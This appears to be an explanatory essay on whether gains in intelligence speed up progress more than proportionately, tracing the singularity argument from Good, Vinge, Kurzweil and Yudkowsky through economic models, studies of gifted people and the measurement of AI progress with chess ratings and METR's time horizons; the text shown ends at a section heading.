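# Accelerating returns to intelligence within a field, and the case for a technological singularity

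## What exactly is claimed, and where does the claim come from?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in history at which machine intelligence drives progress too fast for people to follow or foresee. One argument for expecting it starts from the more modest idea that becoming smarter at some kind of work speeds up that work more than proportionately. The consequences of this idea depend on what the work produces. A better chess player wins more games, but winning doesn't improve anyone's play beyond the practice that the loser also gets. A better AI researcher, however, can build a system that is itself a better AI researcher, and that system can then work on its own successor.

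A field is a bounded kind of work with its own problems and measures of progress, such as chess, drug discovery or AI research. Ability is how well a person or machine does the intellectual work of one field, so a program can have enormous ability in chess and none in medicine. "General intelligence" means only ability that extends across most fields.

### Speed, accelerating returns and feedback

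Writers on the singularity often fail to distinguish three claims about ability. The simplest, which few people dispute, is that more ability means faster progress in a field. A stronger claim is that returns accelerate, meaning that each equal gain in ability adds more to the rate of progress than the one before. The third is that progress in the field creates a feedback loop by raising the ability or number of those who produce further progress.

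Progress in a field compounds only if it feeds back into the ability that produces it. Suppose that doubling a drug-discovery team's ability quadruples the rate at which it finds useful drugs. Returns to ability are then accelerating, but after one doubling the team still finds drugs at a constant rate, four times the old one, both this year and ten years from now. The rate rises further only if someone outside the team increases its ability again. A drug that improved the researchers' own minds would be an exception, because drug discovery would then be increasing the team's ability.

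A toy calculation shows what changes when ability affects its own growth. It assumes that how fast ability grows depends only on its current level, and that the first doubling takes a year.

- If twice the ability gives twice the pace, every later doubling also takes a year. This is exponential growth, a fixed percentage per period.
- If twice the ability gives four times the pace, the second doubling takes six months and the one after it three. This is super-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising.
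- If twice the ability gives only 1.4 times the pace, the second doubling takes about 1.4 years and the next takes two. Ability still rises, but its percentage growth keeps falling.

All three cases have feedback but differ in their returns, so neither claim can replace the other. Real research has complications that the toy model lacks, most importantly that problems may get harder as the easy ones run out.

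### Good's "unquestionably"

The idea that machines might improve machines is older than the word "singularity" in its present use. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) finds a precursor in 1949 lectures, where the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical size for automata that build other automata. Automata below that size can build only simpler ones, but above it the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself.

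The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, turned this into an argument about intelligence. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and then one with that of the baby Newton for "a further small percentage increase in cost". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good wrote that science would then "unquestionably" develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than any science had before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

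Good's argument depends heavily on the claim that getting from an ordinary baby to Newton takes few extra resources, and he hardly defended it. In a footnote, he considered whether very large brains might be impossible to organise, but he didn't pursue the question. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely. In a note at the end of the essay, an editor added that some scientific problems may be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a long time to make progress.

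The version that everyone now quotes came three years later, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It is short enough to set out step by step:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
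4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make.

The argument is fairly secure as far as the third step. If humans could build the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to build a better one. Good clearly meant the process to repeat, since he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. But repetition alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose the first successor is 10 percent more capable than the original machine, the next 5 percent more capable than that, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but their capability never rises much more than a fifth above the original's.

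Good's fourth step therefore needs a premise about the size of the gains, which he did not supply. The philosopher David Chalmers later added one, the "proportionality thesis", and Nick Bostrom restated the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Economic models support the suspicion about Good's word "unquestionably". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the feedback loop hits a bottleneck, an input that extra intelligence cannot quickly replace.

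### Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" to a wide audience. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA symposium, predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence, most likely between 2005 and 2030. Such intelligence would make progress much more rapid, and Vinge saw no reason why that progress would not include still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He thus added dates to Good's loop, along with a claim about knowledge, that past this point "our models must be discarded". He noted that von Neumann had used the word earlier, apparently for ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea. He also described how the singularity might not happen, with hardware leveling off because nobody had managed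 to automate the design work needed for further improvement.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a much broader claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He held that evolution and technology both speed up because each stage supplies the methods for the next, and because successful technologies attract more resources. His main evidence was the computing speed that a given sum of money buys, which he calculated had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He argued that when one technique reaches its limits, another takes over. He took the overall rate of progress to be doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

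Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes the progress of technology as a whole over time. Despite the similar name, it is a different claim from the one that returns to ability accelerate. Much of the speed-up Kurzweil described came from better tools and more money, while human brains stayed the same, so his historical curve cannot show how much an extra unit of ability contributes.

In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, separated three schools of thought: accelerating change (Kurzweil), an event horizon beyond which prediction fails (Vinge), and the intelligence explosion (Good). He argued that their mild forms support one another but their strong forms conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's smooth curves to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, is denying both that such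 machines are unpredictable and that they would change the speed of progress.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) named the premise missing from Good's argument "returns on cognitive reinvestment". This is how much extra thinking power one gets by using thinking power to create better minds, through more computers, faster ones or improved algorithms. He pointed out that people have made compounding gains from agriculture, science and computing without ever being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve the intelligence that produced them. If he is right, past growth is a poor guide to this feedback loop, but history also offers no example of it running at full strength.

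Yudkowsky illustrated the possibilities with a nuclear pile, while warning that he intended no argument by analogy. In a pile, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In the first pile, at Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came late, from decaying fission products. With the same k among the prompt neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both how much each cycle returns and how long the cycle takes. For AI, the length of a cycle is the generation time, from one model to the successor it helps to build.

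His three scenarios are modeled on the nuclear pile. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further step in performance requires exponentially more computing, so reinvestment soon adds almost nothing. "Intelligence combustion" resembles the present world economy, which reinvests its gains and grows roughly exponentially. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and each cycle of reinvestment is short. Good's five steps do not rule out the fizzle.

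### The same words for different things

By 2026 the terms had become more widely used, but there was less agreement about what they meant. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collected definitions from nearly thirty publications, beginning with Good's. "Singularity" alone has very different meanings. The economist William Nordhaus defines it as the point when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, a rate at which output doubles in a little under four years. Robin Hanson, also an economist, meant a world economy that doubles every week to every month. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used "singularities" for models in which machine intelligence or output becomes infinite in finite time. A forecast of "a singularity" could therefore be right under Nordhaus's definition but far off under the last one.

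The term "singularity" has two senses. In the strict sense, it is growth that becomes infinite at a finite date in a model. In the looser sense, it is a rapid break with the past driven by machine intelligence. Vinge and Kurzweil both describe the looser kind. Kurzweil called it a "rupture in the fabric of human history" but added that growth rates would stay finite. Super-exponential growth does not by itself imply a singularity in the strict sense. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite at a finite date.

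The looser sense is the one in the news. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that "we're now, like, in the singularity", which ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained as the point where the technology can improve itself. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists and bankers much the same in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026). He meant that AI had begun to speed up science so much that people struggle to keep up. Both men work for companies with a stake in the claim, but evidence could support or undermine it, and neither man was predicting that anything would become infinite.

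"Recursive self-improvement" has a similar problem. Clark and a colleague at Anthropic have reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Elsewhere, Clark has called this the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories. Other writers define the term broadly. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it covers any process in which AI aids AI research, the research yields better AI, and the better AI aids research still more. The "self" refers only to the structure of this loop, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that includes AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers, in which each cycle must add to the capacity for the next. AI doing a growing share of the work is not enough to show that this condition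 is met.

The term "recursive self-improvement" is more useful in its broad sense, meaning that AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, however strong or weak the effect. We can then say that recursive self-improvement is under way and still ask whether it will speed up, continue at a steady rate or fizzle out.

### What would all have to hold

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of the singularity hypothesis, describes it as a sequence in which artificial agents learn to improve their own intelligence, their intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate, and the result is a fundamental discontinuity in human history. Each step can fail separately. On the second step, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on self-improving AI, points out that improvement over a few generations does not imply sustained acceleration. Once the gaps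 in the sequence are filled in, getting from ability in one field to a singularity requires six conditions.

1. Greater ability must speed up work in the field by an amount that matters.
2. The field must produce ability. AI research does this directly, chess does not, and chip design does it at one remove.
3. The gains of each round must carry over to the next and outweigh the rising difficulty of finding more. Accelerating returns would help a great deal here, though a loop with proportionate returns can also compound.
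4. Nothing else that research needs, such as chips, experiments or plain waiting time, may hold the pace down. Otherwise the field gets a burst of progress and then moves at the speed of its slowest input.
5. Ability at AI research must turn into ability elsewhere, and the other fields must be in a position to use it. AI research could race ahead by itself while medicine waited for its clinical trials.
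6. The acceleration must last long enough. For a singularity in the looser sense, it has to continue until the break with earlier history is unmistakable, and it may level off afterwards. For one in the strict sense, the growth in the model must reach infinity by a finite date, which requires among other things that the generation time shrink rapidly towards zero.

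## Does a small gain in ability bring a large gain in results?

A person who digs 10 percent faster moves 10 percent more earth. Intellectual work may be different, because mistakes compound over a long task, a good result usually takes several skills at once, and some problems are out of reach below a certain level of ability. Each of these can turn a small gain in ability into a large gain in results, but not all of them make returns accelerate.

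### Mistakes in long tasks

If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes it 37 percent of the time. A worker who gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time finishes it about 90 percent of the time, even though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculated how long a task can get before the success rate falls to a given level. If p is the chance of getting each step right, the success rate falls to s after roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The right-hand column below shows this length for a success rate of one half.

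| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Task length with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Going from 90 to 99 percent adds about 60 steps, while going from 99 to 99.9 percent, a gain of less than one percentage point, adds more than 600.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied the same idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. He proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work would have a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

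If an agent's risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the tasks it can do with 80 percent reliability would be about a third as long as those it can do with 50 percent. Tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk per minute falls during a task. But Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such data can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same pattern.

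Experiments that score each step suggest that long tasks are harder than the simple formula implies. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the early steps shared by both versions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then had them keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Seeing their own earlier mistakes made models more likely to err again, although models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones that were just as good at the first step, so testing only single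 steps misses part of the effect of extra ability.

Recent models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for working 3D scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones, but its score fell much less when it worked through the company's Codex coding tool.

Compounding also depends on mistakes going unnoticed. If someone can check each step and redo it when it is wrong, a worker who is right 90 percent of the time needs about 111 attempts to complete 100 steps, and one who is right 99 percent of the time needs about 101. The gap between them is about 10 percent, compared with an enormous gap when no one checks. Extra reliability therefore helps most in work where errors stay hidden until the end, and least where a software test or a proof checker catches them at once.

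### Skills that multiply

In a 1957 paper, the physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, offered an explanation of why some researchers produce much more than others. An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, describes the paper. The figures Shockley gathered on papers and patents from Bell Laboratories and other research institutions roughly followed a lognormal distribution, in which most people produce little and a few produce a great deal.

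Shockley argued that to publish a paper, a researcher must do eight things: think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, profit from criticism, be determined enough to submit the paper, and persist in making the changes the journal wants. If failing at any one of these stops the paper, the rate of publication is proportional to the product of the chances of succeeding at each. Someone who is 50 percent better than average at all eight will publish 1.5 to the eighth power, or nearly 26, times as many papers as someone who is average at all of them. Multiplying many varying factors together also produces a lognormal distribution, as his explanation required.

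The example only works if the average researcher is fairly bad at each hurdle, because no one can clear a hurdle more than 100 percent of the time. If the average researcher clears each one 90 percent of the time, a perfect researcher would publish only 2.3 times as much. Not all of the hurdles call for intelligence, either. The last two largely require coping with rejection, and the blog post mentions a campus where the person with the most grants also had the most rejected applications.

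### Problems with a minimum level of ability

Some problems may be solvable only by people above a certain level of ability, however long others try. Yudkowsky thinks some people probably can't understand linear algebra at all, for example, and that chimpanzees probably wouldn't understand it in a million years, even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another.

The value of a gain in ability depends on how hard the unsolved problems are. If 500 of them are just beyond a field's best researchers, a slight improvement in ability will make all 500 solvable, and the field will seem to advance very suddenly. The next improvement of the same size might add only five. Returns accelerate only as long as each improvement makes more problems solvable, or more valuable ones, than the last improvement of the same size.

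Nobody has mapped the problems of any field in this way, so modelers have to assume a pattern. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes that each percentage improvement in AI removes a fixed percentage of the research tasks that only humans can still do, so each round of improvement lets AI do fewer new tasks than the last. But the remaining tasks may be the ones that delay the rest of the research, and then automating even a few of them is worth a great deal.

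### What exceptionally able people achieve

Some of the best evidence on individuals comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which follows people who were in the top 1 percent of ability for their age as children. They took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, before they turned 13. Park (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, looked at what 2,409 of them had achieved at least 25 years later. Together they had 817 patents and 93 books. Only about 7 percent of the group had any patents, and those who did averaged between four and five each.

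Participants who later earned doctorates, university posts, patents or literary publications had scored higher as children than the rest of the group, by 0.68 to 1.09 standard deviations, depending on the achievement. The 18 who reached tenure-track posts in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at leading American universities had averaged 697 out of 800 in math. Their lowest score was 580, which was higher than the scores of more than 60 percent of the whole group. Whether people excelled in science or the humanities depended mainly on the balance between their math and verbal scores, not on the total.

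Better education might explain such results, so a second study compared people with the same level of degree. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) grouped 1,586 participants by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Within these groups, participants with higher childhood math scores were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication.

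Park points out that the top 1 percent covers more than a third of the whole range of ability, from an IQ of about 137 to above 200. The studies show that extra ability still matters at the very top. This had been disputed, partly because the most able applicants all score near the maximum when they take the SAT at the usual age.

Other causes, such as cumulative advantage (also called the Matthew effect), could produce some of the same pattern. Early success brings money and attention, which bring more success. Readers of the blog post on Shockley objected that this could produce a lognormal distribution even without his hurdles. But a scientific reputation can't have caused a test score at the age of 12, so cumulative advantage alone doesn't explain the link between early scores and later patents. It may well have strengthened the link, if a high score led to better schools and mentors.

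Motivation, money and opportunity are harder to rule out. People with the same degree may have attended very different universities, and the most able children may also have been the most driven. Men in Park's sample were about eight times as likely as women to hold a patent. They scored 0.4 standard deviations higher overall and leaned more towards math, but Park did not test how much of the patent gap came from scores, career choices or unequal opportunities.

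Schwartz, in *Research Productivity and Publication Output*, is more skeptical, arguing that intellectual traits do not help explain why some scholars publish more than others. He says the same of education, institutional support and available time, so if he is right, the most obvious alternative explanations fail too. However, he compared library science with other fields by how much people publish, which can differ greatly from how much they advance their field.

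### Brains or culture?

Yudkowsky's evidence for large returns comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he attributes most of the difference in intelligence to better organization, not size. These changes are modest compared with the difference in what the two species can do. Evolution also made them by blind trial and error, without seeming to slow down. About 3.2 million years separate the early hominid *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. He argues that the later interval should have been far longer if each improvement had been much harder than the last.

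Yudkowsky also argues from the energy that brains use. A more efficient brain could have shrunk and done the same thinking with less energy. Hominid brains instead grew until they took about 20 percent of the body's energy, so additional thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. He admits that this shows "very little quantitatively" about the returns. He also accepts that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger as hominids relied on it more, which could hide diminishing returns. But he notes that the human brain still looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, whereas a vast increase in selection might have produced a new organ.

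The obvious reply, which Yudkowsky sets out himself, is that culture explains most of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved. Humans greatly outnumber chimpanzees, and language lets them pool what they know and pass it on. Any part of the Moon landing that this explains can't also be credited to individual brains. The last thousand years support the reply, since people in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today. Yudkowsky says elsewhere in the same work that the two periods differ mainly because discoveries have had time to build on one another.

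If the great gain came from culture, a species may be able to make it only once, and a machine much smarter than any human would not get a similar gain by inventing language again. Yudkowsky answers that humans may be only just past the threshold for culture, since speech is a slow way to share a skill, while AI systems could copy whole skills from one to another. But he concedes that going from no sharing to a little might help far more than going from a little to perfect sharing, and that records of past growth can hardly settle the matter.

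The two explanations are compatible, because people needed both better brains and the large-scale culture those brains made possible to reach the Moon. Evolution is therefore an example of a limited change in ability with enormous consequences. But it is a single case in which ability, population and communication all changed together, and it gives no estimate of what the next equal improvement would bring.

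### Can many weaker researchers replace one stronger one?

Economists' standard model of research, which Charles Jones published in 1995, assumes that enough weaker researchers can replace a stronger one. It adds all researchers into one total and makes the pace of progress depend on that total. A researcher worth a hundred beginners counts as a hundred units, so a hundred beginners would do just as well. The model can discount the total for duplicated work, but the discount is the same whether the total comes from a few strong researchers or many weaker ones.

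Tadepalli finds this assumption implausible for AI research because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The assumption is convenient because statistics cover the number and cost of researchers, but not their ability. It also does little harm as long as the mix of talent stays about the same. It matters far more in AI, where a company can choose between many copies of a weak model and fewer copies of a strong one.

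Whether more workers can make up for lower ability depends on the work. In the earlier task of 100 steps, where any mistake is fatal, a single worker who is 99 percent reliable per step has a 37 percent chance of finishing. To match that chance with workers who are 90 percent reliable, about 17,000 would have to try independently, and someone would still have to recognize the one good result. If the workers can check each step as they go, a few extra attempts are enough. If the task contains a step that none of them can do, adding workers will not help.

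In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and several strong players advised them. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, according to Yudkowsky, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the result much weaker evidence for the power of a single mind.

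Instead of using a single total, Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement in AI. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on tasks that AI can already do, and raising it is like hiring more workers of the same kind. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do eventually limit progress on the whole, and if only capability improves, a fixed supply of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Neither can replace the other in this model, so it supports the doubt that more workers are enough, but not the view that greater ability would be enough by itself.

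### Which of these effects accelerate?

Returns to ability on long tasks accelerate steeply if we measure ability in percentage points of reliability, but not if we count errors. A worker who makes a tenth as many errors can manage tasks about ten times as long, which is a proportionate return. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this point about AI agents. The length of task an agent can complete has no upper limit, but it is another way of expressing the agent's error rate, which cannot fall below zero. These returns also depend on longer tasks being worth more. In a field where every task has 100 steps, improving from 99.9 to 99.99 percent reliability per step raises the success rate only from 90 to 99 percent, and further improvement can add almost nothing.

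Shockley's multiplied skills give a better case for acceleration, but only if one underlying ability improves several of them together. Doubling one of the eight skills doubles the output, doubling two quadruples it, and doubling all eight multiplies it by 256. Better reasoning might plausibly help a researcher choose a problem, work on it and recognize a worthwhile result. That would be enough for strongly accelerating returns until the researcher rarely failed at any of the three. How much a single ability improves several skills is an empirical question. The skewed distribution of papers and patents can't settle it, because the distribution would look much the same if the skills varied independently.

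The studies of gifted children show that ability matters, but not that its returns accelerate. Even if patents rose more and more steeply with SAT scores, that would not show accelerating returns, because nobody knows whether 50 points near the top of the scale represent the same gain in ability as 50 points lower down. Chess ratings have the same problem.

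## Can returns to intelligence be measured when intelligence has no natural unit?

A ten-meter rope is twice as long as a five-meter one, whether we measure them in meters or feet. Test scores don't work like this. An IQ score, for example, ranks someone among other people, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. Whether returns accelerate can therefore depend on the choice of scale, as it did with reliability on long tasks.

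### One history on three scales

In chess, Elo ratings predict how well players will do against each other. They are the logarithm of a more basic measure called strength, as Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If one player has ten times the strength of another, the odds are ten to one in the first player's favor, and their ratings differ by 400 points.

Suppose that a program gains 400 points every decade and keeps playing against its original version. Leaving draws aside, its history looks like this:

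| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won almost stops rising. All three columns describe the same program playing the same games. Two people may therefore agree on every fact even if one says that chess programs improve linearly and the other says exponentially.

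### If designing machines is like playing chess

The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion in a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. For more than 30 years, the ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line, while their computing power and the performance of their algorithms had grown exponentially. Each doubling of these inputs had added roughly the same number of rating points.

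Felten asked what would happen if machine design worked the same way. Each doubling of a machine's intelligence would then add only a fixed amount to its performance as a designer. If intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to log(I), then its growth over time T is roughly proportional to T log(T). On this curve, 1,000 months of self-improvement produce about 15 times as much growth as 100 months, compared with 10 times on a straight line.

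The argument depends on using Elo ratings to measure performance. Felten calls them the natural measure of chess skill, but a designer's output might instead rise in proportion to strength, the measure behind the odds. The result then depends on how many rating points each doubling of intelligence brings:

- If it brings 60 points, strength rises by a factor of 1.4. The pace of improvement grows with the square root of intelligence, and intelligence grows with the square of time.
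- If it brings 120 points, strength doubles. The pace is proportional to intelligence, which therefore grows exponentially.
- If it brings 240 points, strength quadruples. The pace grows with the square of intelligence, which becomes infinite at a finite date.

In all three cases, the rating still rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, as Felten assumed. His argument therefore no longer supports a prediction of slow growth once the scale is changed.

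Felten's comparison with chess is still a reason for doubt. He says we can't know whether machine design resembles chess, though he finds it very plausible that its returns diminish in a similar way. To find out, someone would have to measure how much faster better designers build better machines, and chess games don't provide that information.

### Are computers 33 million times more intelligent?

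In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes a similar argument from the history of hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence lags behind computing power in this way, it can grow exponentially only if computing power grows faster than exponentially.

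A defender of the singularity can reply that "33 million times more intelligent" sounds absurd mainly because nobody has defined "twice as intelligent". It is similarly absurd to call 30 degrees Celsius "30 times hotter" than 1 degree, but that doesn't tell us whether the difference in temperature is large or small.

Thorstad challenges defenders of the singularity hypothesis to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. Converting chess ratings into odds produces one, but this proves little, because any score that rises steadily can be converted into one that grows exponentially, and taking logarithms reverses the conversion. The straight lines in Thorstad's survey are equally weak evidence for the same reason.

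His other demand, which is harder to meet, is for a reason why more intelligence, on whatever scale the defender chooses, should bring a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers's proportionality thesis asserts that it does, but the thesis needs a scale on which percentages mean something. A chess player who goes from 2,000 to 2,200 points has gained 10 percent in rating and 216 percent in strength. Changing the scale changes the percentage without changing anyone's ability to build machines.

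### When different measures agree

Some conclusions hold on many scales. Ord calls two measures "similar" if either both grow without limit or neither does. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, and if one becomes infinite at a finite date, so does the other.

Suppose ability starts at 1 and reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years, on course to become infinite at year ten. Its base-10 logarithm starts at 0 and reaches 0.3, 1 and 2 at the same times. The logarithm rises much more slowly, but it also becomes infinite at year ten. Similar measures therefore always agree on whether there is a singularity in the strict sense.

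Whether growth is super-exponential can depend on the scale used to measure ability. If ability grows as e to the power of t², where t is time, its percentage growth rate keeps rising. If we measure the same ability by its logarithm, t², the percentage growth rate keeps falling. This is a practical problem because we could observe a rising growth rate, whereas Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether a quantity is headed for infinity.

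Measures that are not similar can differ even on whether a singularity occurs. Engineers often measure a system by its average time between failures. If an AI system stopped making mistakes, this time would become infinite, but its reliability would only reach 100 percent. The infinite value would come from the choice of measure, since the system itself would only be perfect at one kind of work.

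Physicists had the same trouble with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary that nothing inside can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the coordinates he had used. The singularity at the center of the black hole remains in any coordinates.

A narrow measure can also become infinite while a broader one does not. With unlimited computing power, AI could solve many problems it can't solve today. But Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists. In that case, even infinite computing power might not produce a system better than people at everything.

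### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, resembles an average time between failures. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first works out how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to attempt it. METR then fits a curve to each AI agent's results and finds the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. The horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours to do a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

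If the horizon became infinite, AI could do tasks of this kind however long they were, but Ord notes that it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. An infinite horizon probably wouldn't bring the generation time close to zero, since the horizon measures how long a task AI can do, not how fast AI does it.

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, estimated that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that this horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later calculated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. In November 2026, METR published an update that used much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that the best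 models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate.

The percentage growth rate has risen, so growth has been super-exponential on this scale. But a tenfold increase in the horizon does not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. If an AI system improved steadily, its progress would look fast on the short tasks and then seem to slow down.

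This can't explain the recent growth, because the best models had already passed the 30-minute mark by March 2025. The increase from 50 minutes to a 40-hour week was about five and a half doublings in 20 months.

The rate of growth is also more certain than the horizons. If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. An error that grew with the length of the task could distort the doubling time more. Such an error is a real possibility, because most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

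A more serious limitation is the kind of work that METR tests. Its earlier tasks came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but time horizons differed greatly between fields. The November update added a few tasks that require judgment. In one, AI models had to design tests that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff found none of the results good enough.

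Results from everyday work are also less impressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the two companies. Naam calculated that, for tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October 2026, Naam found, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation, so its doubling time over that period was longer.

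The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, including the two that scored highest on the index.

### Measuring what a fixed result costs

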